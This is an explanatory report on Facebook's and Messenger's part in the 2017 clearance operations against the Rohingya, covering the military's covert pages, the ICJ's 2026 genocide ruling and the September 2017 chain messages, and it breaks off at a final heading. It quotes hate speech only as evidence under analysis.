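# Facebook and Messenger during the 2017 clearance operations against the Rohingya

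## Myanmar, Facebook and the attacks of August 2017

In late August 2017 the Tatmadaw, Myanmar's armed forces, began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The military called its campaign "clearance operations" and described it as a hunt for insurgents. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that decides disputes between states, found that Myanmar had committed genocide.

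By August 2017, Facebook was the main place people in Myanmar went for news. Posts hostile to the Rohingya circulated there before and during the clearance operations. In September 2017, chain messages on Messenger, the company's private messaging service, warned Buddhists of an imminent attack by Muslims, and Muslims of one by Buddhists. Hostility to the Rohingya was already decades old when Facebook arrived, and it was written into the country's laws.

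### Citizenship and Buddhist nationalism

Before 2017 most Rohingya in Myanmar lived in three townships in northern Rakhine State, near the border with Bangladesh. They speak a language close to that of Chittagong, across the border, and trace their presence in Rakhine back many generations. Successive governments have called them "Bengalis" and treated them as illegal immigrants.

The Rohingya once had a stronger legal position. After independence in 1948 many held identity papers and voted, and a few sat in parliament. But the Citizenship Law of 1982 reserves full citizenship mainly for members of "national races", meaning peoples whom the state regards as settled in the country before 1823, the year before Britain's first war of conquest there. The official list names 135 such groups and omits the Rohingya. The law also created two lesser grades of citizenship, but applicants for naturalisation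 had to prove that their families had lived in the country before independence, and few Rohingya had papers that officials would accept. This left them a people without a state, as *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (Pronti, 2026) describes them. From the 1990s the authorities gave many Rohingya temporary "white cards", which did not confer citizenship but let holders vote in 2010. The government cancelled the cards in 2015, a few months before the next general election.

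As stateless people, Rohingya needed permits to travel and to marry, and local orders in parts of northern Rakhine limited couples to two children. In 2012 fighting between Buddhists and Muslims in Rakhine drove about 140,000 people from their homes, most of them Rohingya, and many were still living in camps five years later.

The anti-Muslim movement Ma Ba Tha grew up after that fighting, during a political opening. In 2011 Myanmar's generals had handed power to a semi-civilian government, which freed political prisoners and stopped censoring newspapers before publication. Those freed included Wirathu, a monk from Mandalay jailed in 2003 for inciting violence against Muslims. He became the best-known preacher of a campaign called 969, which urged Buddhists to shop only with other Buddhists. In 2013 monks founded a larger and better organised body, the Association for the Protection of Race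 and Religion, known by its Burmese acronym, Ma Ba Tha.

Ma Ba Tha's message was that Muslims, around 4 per cent of the population, would overrun a Buddhist country through marriage, births and immigration. It also ran Sunday schools and handed out disaster relief, which won it supporters who had no particular interest in Wirathu. In 2015 parliament passed four laws that it had campaigned for, on interfaith marriage, religious conversion, monogamy and the spacing of births. In May 2017, three months before the clearance operations, the country's highest Buddhist authority ordered the organisation to stop using its name. Branches carried on under other names, and prominent monks kept their followers on Facebook.

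### How Myanmar came online

Hardly any of those followers had used the internet at the start of the decade. A state monopoly had kept mobile connections scarce, and a SIM card cost nearly $1,000. By early 2014 the price was just over $1, according to Schissler, a scholar who has studied Facebook's part in the violence. The government had opened the market to two foreign operators, Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar, and both began selling service in 2014. Less than a year after the price fell, nearly 60 per cent of the population owned a mobile phone, and in 2016 the share passed 80 per cent. Most of these phones were smartphones, so many people got their first phone and their first internet access at about the same time.

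The share of the new owners who used Facebook is much less certain. Schissler found figures from 35 to 85 per cent of phone owners, often with the remark that Myanmar had more Facebook accounts than people. If that is right, the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of users. Facebook's lack of a rival is clearer. People also sent messages through Viber and WhatsApp, but few used Twitter or Instagram, and TikTok became prominent only in 2018 and 2019. A 2019 survey of the country's digital habits, which Schissler quotes, described Facebook as "Google, LinkedIn, Tinder, Tumblr, and Reddit, all in one".

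Facebook became the main source of news partly because phone shops commonly installed the app and opened an account for the buyer. In 2016 the company and the state operator, MPT, introduced Free Basics, a service that let customers read a stripped-down Facebook without paying for data. Private daily newspapers, which had returned only in 2013 after an absence of half a century, could reach readers faster through Facebook than through their own websites. Ministries and the military also posted their announcements there. Someone looking for news of Rakhine in August 2017 would probably have seen a newspaper's report, the commander-in-chief's statement and a neighbour's rumour in the same feed, all in the same format.

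That list was the News Feed, which Facebook's software selected and ranked separately for each user. It drew on several kinds of source:

- **Posts.** Anyone with an account could publish text, pictures or video, either to friends or to everybody. A reader who shared a post put it before a new set of people, and comments and reactions could also carry it further.
- **Pages.** A page was a public outlet for an organisation, a business or a well-known person. Any number of people could follow it. Its administrators posted under the page's name and their own names did not appear, so a page about a pop singer could belong to anyone.
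- **Groups.** A group gathered members around a shared interest, and all of them could post. Some groups were open to any reader. Others showed their content only to members whom an administrator had let in.

A Messenger message went only to one person or to the members of a conversation. No software ranked it against other items, and no public counter showed how often people forwarded it. It spread when recipients sent it to their own contacts, so it arrived from someone the reader knew. Researchers could collect public posts and see how many people had shared them, at least until someone deleted them, but a chain message left a trace only in the company's systems and on recipients' phones.

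### From the 2016 operations to the flight

The first clearance operations began ten months before those of August 2017. On 9 October 2016, Rohingya militants who later took the name Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA) raided three border police posts in northern Rakhine and killed nine officers. The Tatmadaw responded with a sweep through Rohingya villages that lasted into February 2017, and tens of thousands of people crossed into Bangladesh. UN human rights staff who interviewed refugees there reported mass killings and gang rapes, and judged it very likely that the security forces had committed crimes against humanity. Pronti notes that The Gambia, the West African state that brought the case at the ICJ, dated the start of the campaign to October 2016 rather than August 2017.

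In the first half of August 2017 the Tatmadaw moved fresh infantry units into Rakhine. On 24 August a commission that Myanmar's government had set up under the former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan published its final report, which recommended a review of the 1982 citizenship law. A few hours later, early on 25 August, ARSA members, many of them villagers with knives and sticks, attacked about 30 police posts and an army base. The government said it had lost 12 people and declared ARSA a terrorist organisation the same day. Amnesty International later concluded that ARSA fighters had also massacred Hindus in one village that morning, and put the number killed there and in a nearby village at up to 99.

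The clearance operations began at once, and many of the worst killings took place within the first week. Soldiers attacked the villages of Chut Pyin and Maung Nu on 27 August and Min Gyi, also known as Tula Toli, on 30 August. The ICJ later examined these three attacks in the greatest detail. By 5 September well over 100,000 people had reached Bangladesh. Aung San Suu Kyi, who led the civilian government, told diplomats on 19 September that there had been no clearance operations since 5 September, but Human Rights Watch found from satellite images that dozens of villages burned after that date.

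ARSA announced a one-month ceasefire on 10 September. The next day the UN's human rights chief called the situation "a textbook example of ethnic cleansing". The Messenger warnings circulated during these same days, while refugees were still crossing and much of the country expected further attacks. By the end of the month the number of refugees had passed 500,000. It rose above 700,000 in the following year, and *Myanmar becomes first state found responsible for genocide by UN court* (Bragg, 2026) gives a total of more than 740,000.

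Nobody has a count of the dead, and the estimates measure different things. The Tatmadaw investigated its own conduct and reported in November 2017 that its troops had killed 376 "terrorists" and no innocent people. In December, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières published the results of its survey of refugee households in the Bangladeshi camps. It estimated that violence had killed at least 6,700 Rohingya between 25 August and 24 September, including at least 730 children under five. This estimate is probably low, because it leaves out families with no member who reached the camps. In 2018 the Fact-Finding Mission, the UN Human Rights Council's investigation of abuses in Myanmar, described an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths as conservative.

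### The judgment of November 2026

The Gambia brought its case in November 2019 with the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a body of 57 mostly Muslim countries. The Gambia sued under the 1948 Genocide Convention, which defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". The acts were easier to prove than the intent. The Gambia alleged four kinds of act, and the court found three proved: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures to prevent births. According to deHahn (2026), in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*, the court did not find enough evidence for the fourth, deliberately imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group.

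The judges disagreed about intent. The finding did not require an order to destroy the Rohingya, because a court can infer intent to destroy from a pattern of conduct if no other inference is reasonable. Myanmar argued that its forces had been fighting ARSA. The court accepted that ARSA's attacks had happened but found that much of the security forces' conduct was inconsistent with a campaign against insurgents, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unsigned guide to the judgment. Troops had burned Rohingya villages while leaving neighbouring ones alone, and had singled out children. Nine judges held that genocidal intent was the only reasonable explanation.

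The six dissenting judges did not dispute that the security forces had committed grave abuses, but they considered forced displacement and collective punishment reasonable alternative explanations. Klasfeld (2026), in *The Rewind*, likewise reports that the bench broadly agreed on the facts and that the dissenters accepted the conduct may have amounted to war crimes or crimes against humanity. The narrow vote therefore reflects disagreement about what the people in command were trying to achieve, and leaves little doubt about what happened in the villages.

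*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* cites the court's finding that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives "about 10,000". The judges accepted this estimate but did not count the deaths themselves. They also put the share of the group killed at 1.2 per cent, which deHahn takes as a share of all Rohingya in the country and Klasfeld as a share of those in northern Rakhine. Klasfeld's reading fits the figures better, because 10,000 is 1.2 per cent of roughly 830,000. That total is consistent with the north, where those who fled made up more than four-fifths of the Rohingya population. The court also found that the operations had wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages.

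In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice considered hate speech as evidence of intent. It found that official rhetoric had portrayed the Rohingya as subhuman and as a violent threat. The judgment includes eight paragraphs under the heading "Facebook military network". By 14 votes to one, the court rejected a separate charge that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide.

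The court had never found a state responsible for committing genocide. It ordered Myanmar to prosecute suspects, let the Rohingya return safely and pay compensation, but its only means of enforcement is to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (AFP, 2026) reported that Myanmar's government rejected the ruling the next day as unfair and a "great disappointment". On 29 November hardline monks who support the military led street protests against the ruling.

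The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), the UN body that collects evidence for courts, explains in *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026) that the proceedings dealt with the government's responsibility, not the criminal liability of individuals. Only states can be parties to ICJ cases, so Facebook was not a party. The judges had no claim before them about how the company designed the News Feed, how many Burmese speakers it employed or how it answered warnings, and they did not decide whether Facebook bears any legal responsibility for what happened in Rakhine.

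## Public posts during the clearance operations

### Officials and soldiers

Min Aung Hlaing, the Tatmadaw's commander-in-chief, defended the clearance operations on his Facebook page. At the start of September 2017, about a week after they began, he posted that the "Bengali problem" had become "an unfinished job" under earlier governments. The Fact-Finding Mission later cited this remark in concluding that the scale and organisation of the operations pointed to planning by Tatmadaw leaders. On 16 September he wrote that the Rohingya had never been an ethnic group in Myanmar and called for unity on the issue as a national cause.

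Reuters reported in 2018 that a lieutenant in one of the infantry divisions flown to Rakhine had posted about the journey on 10 August. A friend urged him in the comments to crush the Muslims, using a slur for them, and he replied, "Will do."

At the ICJ in January 2026, The Gambia's lawyer Jessica Jones quoted a soldier speaking in a Facebook video from August 2017. "We will clear the villages where those animals live," he said, according to UN News' *Myanmar's Rohingya people called 'Muslim dogs' before attacks, ICJ hears* (2026). He told his listeners to bring a sword or a stick if they could carry one. Troops had guns, so he was probably talking to civilians. Jones called the video "clear encouragement of genocidal violence". Her quotation does not show how many people watched it or whether any of them then joined an attack.

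The civilian government also used Facebook, mainly to accuse others. On 27 August the office of State Counsellor Aung San Suu Kyi said it was investigating reports that aid workers had helped "extremist terrorists" besiege a village. It published a photograph of World Food Programme biscuits that it said were found in a militant camp. The UN's human rights chief called such statements irresponsible, and aid workers feared for their safety.

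### Nationalists, ordinary users and false photographs

Anti-Muslim rumours had been building on Facebook for months before August 2017. Alan Davis told the Guardian in 2018 that posts had become more organised and more militarised over that time. Davis led a two-year study of hate speech in Myanmar for the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, a charity that trains journalists. His team found invented stories that mosques in Yangon were stockpiling weapons to blow up Buddhist pagodas. Users had shared pictures of signs declaring villages "Muslim-free" more than 11,000 times.

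Comments were often more violent than the posts above them. Rohingya Vision, a Rohingya news outlet, describes one post from the second half of 2017 that drew more than 200 comments calling for people to shoot, kill or expel the Rohingya. The post appeared on a page the military secretly ran. The military also ran fake accounts that argued in comment threads, so some of those comments may have come from its staff.

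Rohingya activists used Facebook to publish videos and casualty reports from villages that journalists could not reach. But supporters abroad also shared pictures from other disasters. On 29 August Turkey's deputy prime minister, Mehmet Şimşek, posted four photographs on Twitter as evidence of the killings. The BBC traced one to Rwanda in 1994 and another to Indonesia in 2003. He deleted the post, but on 6 September the State Counsellor's office said on Facebook that the photographs were only the tip of "a huge iceberg of misinformation" that served the terrorists.

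The government's side also spread false photographs that week. Journalists on an official tour of northern Rakhine received pictures that appeared to show Muslims setting fire to their own houses, which was the government's standard explanation for the burned villages. The government's spokesman, Zaw Htay, shared the pictures online. Reporters then recognised two of the supposed arsonists as Hindus they had just met at a shelter for displaced people. One of them, a woman, had covered her hair with what looked like a tablecloth. Another picture, presented as Rohingya militants in training, was from Bangladesh's 1971 war of independence.

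The staged arson pictures were more false than Şimşek's photographs, because they hid who was burning the villages, while his misrepresented killings that were really happening. Readers in Yangon or Mandalay had little way to tell either set from real photographs, because the authorities kept independent reporters out of the area except on official tours.

### The military's hidden pages

The Tatmadaw also posted through pages that gave no sign of belonging to it. The best evidence for this is IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (March 2024), which examined posts from July to December 2017 on 43 pages that Facebook removed in August 2018. This period includes the clearance operations and the 55 days before the ARSA attacks.

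Facebook had removed six of the 43 pages for human rights violations and the other 37 for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for groups of accounts or pages that work together while hiding who runs them. The Irrawaddy, a Myanmar news outlet, reported that five of the six pages were openly military. The other 37 had no visible connection to the armed forces, and some covered celebrities and popular culture. IIMM found hate speech on all six pages and on 30 of the 37.

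IIMM counted 10,485 items of hate speech across the network, or about 57 a day. The count depends on IIMM's own definition of hate speech, which evidently covers much more than calls to kill. The themes included claims that the Rohingya would "Islamise" the country, that they were terrorists, and that their birth rate threatened Burmese racial purity. Pages also copied one another, so there were probably far fewer than 10,485 different messages. The total covers July to December, so it does not by itself show whether the military posted more after the operations began.

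Three kinds of evidence linked the pages. Many had the same creators, administrators or editors. Identical material often appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes. Many pages also posted from the same IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, including addresses that the military used. A shared address alone would be weak evidence, since mobile operators often put many customers behind one, but it is much stronger when the administrators and the timing also match.

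These links show who controlled the pages, but not how the work was organised. The main source on that is The New York Times' *A Genocide Incited on Facebook, With Posts From Myanmar's Military* (2018), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the operation. They said the military had begun the work several years earlier and had assigned as many as 700 people to it.

By their account, the staff set up pages about pop stars, models and a beauty queen, or took over existing ones, and posted harmless material until the pages had large followings. The staff then mixed in false news and lurid photographs. One page belonged to Ohn Maung, an army sniper who had become famous after being wounded. People followed it for his descriptions of a soldier's daily life, and a military team later used it to portray the Rohingya as terrorists. Fake accounts spread the posts, shouted down critics and provoked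 arguments. One source said these accounts often posted pictures of corpses as proof of massacres by Rohingya that had not taken place.

The teams that targeted the Rohingya also spread rumours about Aung San Suu Kyi, including a story that she had gone to South Korea for Botox injections. Two of the sources said that having to do this had hurt morale.

IIMM's findings support much of this account, including the celebrity pages and the central control. The figure of 700 comes only from the unnamed sources. Hunt reports in *International Court* (2026) that The Gambia's lawyers told the ICJ in January 2026 that hundreds of military operatives had taken part, but a lawyer's statement is not independent evidence for the number.

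The security forces ran other pages besides the 43. "Anti Terrorist News", a page of security reports and alleged terrorist activity, opened on 28 August 2017, three days after the ARSA attacks. Facebook removed it in 2020 along with two newer pages and attributed all three to members of the police. DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020) describes some of the page's posts as resembling police dispatches.

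### What the ICJ made of the posts

The Gambia based much of its argument about propaganda on IIMM's study, as the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* explains. It wanted to show that the state itself had produced the hatred. Its lawyer Arsalan Suleman listed propaganda themes his team had found, including claims that the Rohingya were not a people, that they threatened the nation's existence, and that reported atrocities were invented.

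In its review of Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, the International Court of Justice discussed the covert pages directly after discussing the public statements of Min Aung Hlaing and the Tatmadaw. It counted hate speech among the state's acts. According to the judgment, which deHahn quotes, the state's conduct had contributed to a climate favourable to "targeting a group for destruction".

This finding was one of several that helped the court infer intent. The judges treated hate speech, discriminatory laws, earlier military operations and forced displacement as the general context of the campaign. They then considered how soldiers chose their targets, the sexual violence and attacks on children, and the scale of the operations. Three of the 48 paragraphs on these factors concern hate speech. The posts could not have proved intent on their own, because an army can publish vicious propaganda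 without meaning to destroy the people it describes, but they made it harder to explain the killings as a response to insurgents.

It is less clear how heavily the judges relied on IIMM's Facebook study. IIMM's *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) reports that they gave considerable weight to six of the nine analytical reports IIMM had shared. The Facebook study was among the nine, but IIMM does not name the six.

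The court found that the state spread hate speech, but the charge of incitement failed. The two findings are compatible because the Genocide Convention treats direct and public incitement as a separate wrong. A post that calls the Rohingya vermin may show what its author thinks of them, but incitement requires something closer to an instruction. Appeal judges at the UN tribunal for Rwanda made the same distinction in 2007, holding that hate speech is not incitement to genocide unless it directly calls for genocide.

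The soldier's video is closer to an instruction than the other posts described here, but The Gambia still lost its claim of incitement. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the court did find that Myanmar had broken its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing to hold back the civilians who joined its forces' attacks.

### A surge in a Ma Ba Tha group

The court had to decide what Myanmar intended, not whether the posts changed anybody's behaviour. The figure that people cite most often on the second question comes from Raymond Serrato, a social media researcher. He collected about 15,000 posts from a Facebook group of 55,000 Ma Ba Tha supporters, starting in June 2016. Activity rose sharply on 24 and 25 August 2017, and interactions with posts increased by 200 per cent.

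The date of 24 August looks odd because ARSA attacked in the early hours of the 25th, but time zones may explain it. Facebook's data tools used Universal Time, six and a half hours behind Myanmar, so a post written at two in the morning on 25 August would carry the previous day's date. The Annan commission's report also came out on 24 August and may have angered the same people.

Serrato's data are good evidence that committed nationalists reacted quickly and in large numbers. But the ARSA attacks can explain both the online reaction and the violence, so the data only weakly support the claim that posts caused violence. News of dead policemen would have drawn angry comments in a nationalist group whether or not the army then went into the villages. The army had its own reasons to respond to the attacks and had moved its troops into Rakhine weeks earlier. An interaction may also be only a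 click, and it does not show where the person was or what he did next. Many members of a group like this probably lived hundreds of miles from the killing.

A surge in posts before an attack would not prove that the posts contributed to it, because people post more when they expect trouble and their expectation may be correct.

### Did Facebook contribute to the violence?

The claim that Facebook contributed to the violence can refer to several effects, each of which needs its own evidence. Posts might have made soldiers more willing to kill, or drawn local civilians into the attacks. They might also have persuaded people in the rest of the country to support the operations, or at least not to object, which could have mattered to a government that had to face elections.

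UN investigators have often been quoted as saying that Facebook played a "determining role", for example by APC, an international network that campaigns for internet rights. The phrase comes from Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the Fact-Finding Mission. He was speaking to reporters in March 2018 about social media in general, although he added that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook. The Mission's report, published later that year, was more careful. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and said hate speech had undoubtedly made people more receptive to calls for violence. But it left open how far posts and messages had led to actual violence, and asked for an independent and thorough examination of the question. A human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned came to much the same view in November 2018, noting that posts had been linked to offline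 violence but that the relationship was not fully understood.

Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), arguing that the algorithms of Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, had "substantially contributed" to the atrocities. Its case concerns the News Feed more than any particular post. The feed ranked posts partly by how likely each user was to react, comment or share. Hostile and frightening posts tend to provoke reactions, so the feed would show them to more people, who would react in turn. The company earned money from the time people spent on the site, and Amnesty argues that the company knew of the danger and left the system running.

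Amnesty supported this with internal company documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, made public in 2021. In one, from 2019, staff wrote that they had compelling evidence that features such as recommendations and ranking for engagement helped hate speech flourish. Another, from 2020, concerned a video of the monk Wirathu. More than 70 per cent of its views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had been watching something else.

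The documents make amplification in Myanmar very plausible. But the first is about Facebook worldwide and the second is about video suggestions three years after the clearance operations, so neither measures what the News Feed did in August 2017. The military's pages would have reached many readers without ranking, because people had chosen to follow them. The effect of ranking is the difference between what users saw and what they would have seen in a plain list of the newest posts, and nobody has published that comparison for Myanmar. Even a large difference would show only that more people saw the posts, not that seeing them made anyone more likely to take part in violence or approve of it.

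Schissler objected in 2024 that most research on Facebook's role had looked only at content about the victims. Researchers defined hate speech or misinformation first and then collected matching posts, which left out what members of the majority wrote about themselves and each other. One of his examples is a post that called a BBC journalist a "traitor" for his reporting on the Rohingya. The post attacks the journalist rather than the Rohingya, but it warns other people against sympathising with them. He makes an exception for *Hate Speech Ignited*, a report by 22 Myanmar civil society organisations, because it did not start from a fixed definition.

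The objection seems right. A count of hate speech like IIMM's, however many slurs it included, would presumably leave out Ohn Maung's descriptions of army life, yet these drew followers to the sniper's page and may have made them trust what came later. But Schissler's point is about which posts to study, and patriotic posts need the same test as hateful ones before anyone can say that they contributed to the killing.

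That test would need records that only the company could have supplied. The most important would show which users saw which posts, when and in which township, and whether each post reached them through a page they followed, a friend's share or a recommendation. Technology companies also routinely test new versions of their software on randomly chosen users. If Facebook changed the ranking for some users in Myanmar in 2017, comparing them with the other users there would show how much the ranking amplified hateful posts. The Fact-Finding Mission regretted that Facebook could not provide even country-specific figures on the spread of hate speech.

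Researchers would then have to link exposure with violence. One possible method comes from a study of Rwanda. During the 1994 genocide, the radio station RTLM urged Hutus to kill Tutsis, but hills blocked its signal in some villages. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared the number of people later prosecuted in villages with and without reception, and estimated in 2014 that the broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of participation in the violence. A similar study of Rakhine could compare villages that had mobile coverage by August 2017 with villages that did not, if it also had dated records of who attacked each one.

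Investigators could learn something about local civilians from Facebook activity in the area, but very little about the army, which did most of the killing. The soldiers came from bases elsewhere in the country, and if they read Facebook at all, they had been reading it there. To learn whether the posts affected them, investigators would need both the orders the soldiers received and their own accounts of why they acted.

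## The Messenger chain messages of September 2017

While villages were still burning in northern Rakhine, two anonymous warnings spread through the rest of the country on Messenger. One told Buddhists that Muslims would attack on Monday 11 September 2017, and the other told Muslims to expect trouble from Buddhist nationalists the same day.

### What the messages said

Victoire Rio was working at Phandeeyar, a technology hub in Yangon, when the messages appeared, and she reported them to Facebook. She later printed both, with rough English translations, in *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (Rio, 2020). Both messages contain the word "kalar", a slur for people of South Asian descent, especially Muslims.

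| | Message to Buddhists | Message to Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Be warned and stay alert" | "Dear Islam brotherhood, be warned and stay alert" |
| Threat | "The Kalar are planning to launch a Jihad" | Ma Ba Tha and "extremist nationalists" will launch "an anti kalar movement" |
| Date and place | Monday 11 September, no place given | Monday 11 September, in Yangon |
| Further claim | The army already has orders to get ready with guns | None |
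| Request | Warn friends, forward the message and unite | Forward the message "to our brothers" |

The similar wording suggests that one person or team wrote both messages, although stock phrases and a single translator could explain some of the similarity. The word "kalar" is also odd in a message supposedly from one Muslim to another. The writer may have been an outsider or repeating the nationalists' language.

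Accounts of the message to Muslims differ. The New York Times said in October 2018 that it warned of anti-Muslim protests being organised by nationalist monks. Mozur (2018), in *Groups in Myanmar fire back at Zuckerberg*, wrote that it warned of violence. The word "movement" in Rio's translation could mean either. The difference matters because a family can stay away from a protest but may feel it has to defend itself against an attack.

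BuzzFeed reported that the messages urged each community to take up arms. *Dangerous Speech, Anti-Muslim Violence, and Facebook in Myanmar* (Fink 2018) also says that they told people to arm themselves. Rio's translations contain no such instruction, and the closest passage is the claim about the army's orders. Other versions may have circulated, since anyone who copied the text could change it.

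### From 5 to 11 September

The message to Buddhists built on a threat the military had already announced. On 5 September the commander-in-chief's office warned on Facebook of a plot, prepared in a foreign country, to attack Naypyidaw, Yangon, Mandalay and Mawlamyine. The post claimed that people from Myanmar had gone abroad about four months earlier to learn to make bombs, according to Coconuts' *Myanmar military warns of 'foreign country' sponsoring 'terrorist attacks' in Yangon*. Mon News' *Mon State increases security after warnings about terrorist plots* reports that, in response, administrators in Ye township, in the south-east, had to report unusual incidents every hour and police announced a ban on firecrackers.

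Rio dates the chain messages to 6–11 September. On Saturday 9 September she warned Facebook by email that the messages could set off violence across the country, according to *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), a retrospective by the Myanmar Internet Project, a group of researchers and activists.

WIRED's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later recalled getting a phone call about the messages on a Saturday morning. If he took the call in California, it was Saturday night or very early Sunday in Yangon, thirteen and a half hours ahead, and only about a day remained.

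BuzzFeed's account implies that Facebook stopped the messages three days after they first appeared, and Fink's implies four. Counting from 6 September, that would be Saturday or Sunday, but Rio's dates suggest that some copies were still circulating on Monday. Deleting a message at that stage could keep it from new readers but would not reassure people who had already read it.

### How the messages spread

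Many recipients got the warning from a friend or relative who had passed it on as it asked. Tin Win, a teacher in Mandalay, told The New York Times (*A War of Words Puts Facebook at the Center of Myanmar's Rohingya*, 2017) that he did not know who had started it. The Myanmar organisations that reported the messages said somebody had also deliberately sent them to large numbers of people, many of whom did not know the sender personally.

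Strangers could message people fairly easily. Rio writes that Myanmar users commonly accepted friend requests from people they had never met, and often had two accounts. Messenger normally held strangers' messages in a separate folder until the recipient accepted them, but messages from Facebook friends went straight to the inbox.

Forwarding spreads a message faster when many people send it at the start. If everyone who gets a warning passes it to two new people, a warning from one sender reaches about 1,000 people in the tenth round of forwarding, while a warning from 100 senders reaches 1,600 in the fourth. The organisations believed the messages had reached thousands of people and perhaps hundreds of thousands, but Facebook has not published a count.

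People in Myanmar usually shared material by copying and pasting it, according to *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis*. A pasted warning has no link to the original and looks as though the sender wrote it. Deleting one copy leaves the others in place. The rumours also spread outside Facebook's services. *Myanmar gov't vows to take action against instigation for violence* (PacificSentinel, 2017), a reposted report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, mentions mobile phone messages as well as social media.

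Amnesty's argument about amplification does not apply to the private messages, because no software ranked Messenger conversations. The News Feed's ranking may have helped the rumours indirectly, because pages, groups and individual users also repeated them in public. Rio says this repetition made the rumours more believable.

### Why warn both sides?

Buddhists and Muslims each received a warning, so each group could mistake the other's precautions for signs of an attack. Muslims had reason to shut their shops, gather at the mosque after dark or keep a stick by the door, and a Buddhist who had read about a coming jihad could take any of this as confirmation. Muslims could likewise take a Buddhist neighbourhood watch as the start of the nationalists' campaign. If only Buddhists had been warned, they might have seen their Muslim neighbours going about their business and concluded that the warning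 was false.

Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. The messages could create this dilemma without persuading anyone to start a fight, because each community only had to believe that the other might.

There were signs of this in Muslim social media groups. Reuters' *Rohingya crisis fans communal tensions across Myanmar* found members worrying about attacks on mosques and proposing tighter security, while Muslim elders urged restraint. The government was increasing security at Buddhist pagodas, including those on Mandalay Hill. Official precautions could also make the rumours more convincing, since a Buddhist who had read that the army was getting its guns ready might then see soldiers on patrol.

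Joint patrols were a better response because each community could see what the other was doing. From 9 September, a team of 100 soldiers, police, militia, religious leaders and members of the public patrolled Myawaddy, a town on the Thai border. One resident told Karen News that people were no longer afraid but still cautious (*Security Tightened in Myawaddy to Quell Public Fear*, 2017).

In Mandalay, Buddhists and Muslims joined police patrols after motorcyclists rode through one township on the Monday night shouting anti-Muslim slogans. Kyaw Ye Lynn, who reported this for Turkey's Anadolu Agency, quoted a local administrator as saying that the patrols were meant to keep out agitators from elsewhere.

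The civilian government had put out its own statement late on Saturday 9 September. It asked people to report anyone inciting violence and, according to Reuters, threatened legal action against those who spread rumours that could lead to religious conflict.

### Fear and violence outside Rakhine

Tin Win, the Mandalay teacher, told his family not to go outside on 11 September. In the Irrawaddy delta, a man told Kyaw Ye Lynn that his elderly parents had left their cashew farm for a nearby village where people patrolled at night. Students also returned to the village from Pathein, the regional capital, as anonymous warnings spread by social media and text message.

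In press coverage collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *Myanmar*, civil society groups later said that the messages had "paralyzed major cities". That may overstate it, but people hundreds of miles from the clearance operations were clearly frightened enough to change their plans. The military had also contributed to this fear by announcing shortly before that terrorists were about to attack the main cities.

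In an open letter to Zuckerberg in April 2018, six Myanmar organisations said that the messages had led to at least three violent incidents, though no bloodshed. They partly credited peacebuilding and interfaith groups for preventing bloodshed. WIRED identifies two of the incidents: an attempt to burn an Islamic school, and the ransacking of Muslim shops and houses in a town in central Myanmar. The third remains unidentified.

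The town was almost certainly Taungdwingyi, in Magway Region, where a mob attacked Muslim property on Sunday 10 September. A local politician told Radio Free Asia that seven or eight young men arrived first, wearing masks or with soot on their faces (*Myanmar Mob Attacks Muslim Home, Marches on Mosque*). They threw stones at the home of a Muslim butcher. The crowd grew to at least 50 and moved through the neighbourhood, damaging houses and shopfronts and singing the national anthem.

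The mob then marched on a mosque. The imam told Reuters that he and others had turned off the lights and slipped out. Police dispersed the crowd with rubber bullets before it could damage the building, according to Htun Khaing's *4 arrested in Taungdwingyi after attack on Muslim homes, businesses*. A man who ran a clinic in the town told Kyaw Ye Lynn that the mob had incited local Buddhists to destroy a mosque, but the imam described only a threatened attack, so the mosque probably survived.

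It is unclear how much the chain messages contributed to the violence. One of the town's members of parliament told Htun Khaing that police and residents believed the suspects had an existing dispute with the occupant of the first house and had used religion to gather support. Htet Khaung Linn and Aung Nyein Chan, in *Witnesses recall a Buddhist mob assault on Muslim neighbors in central Myanmar*, reported that the attackers were angry about the ARSA attacks. Mizzima, a Myanmar news outlet, reported that the town had held an interfaith meeting two days before the violence.

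A warning of jihad the next day could have made it easier to turn a private quarrel into a riot. The evidence for this is mainly the timing and the judgement of the organisations that were following the messages. To establish the connection, investigators would need to know whether the men who started or joined the riot had received the warning.

The school is harder to identify. M-Media (2017) reported that somebody had thrown a petrol bomb at the women's dormitory of an Islamic school on 11 September, and that students and staff had put out the fire. The target and timing fit WIRED's description. The trustees told police about the attack but did not open a case because they feared the consequences. A police officer said he knew nothing about the attack.

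These incidents were separate from the killings in Rakhine. The three village attacks that the ICJ examined most closely took place a week or more before the chain messages began, so the messages cannot have caused them. The clearance operations continued after 6 September, but the military had already begun them. At most, the messages could have strengthened support for the operations among people who now expected an attack in their own towns.

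### Who sent them?

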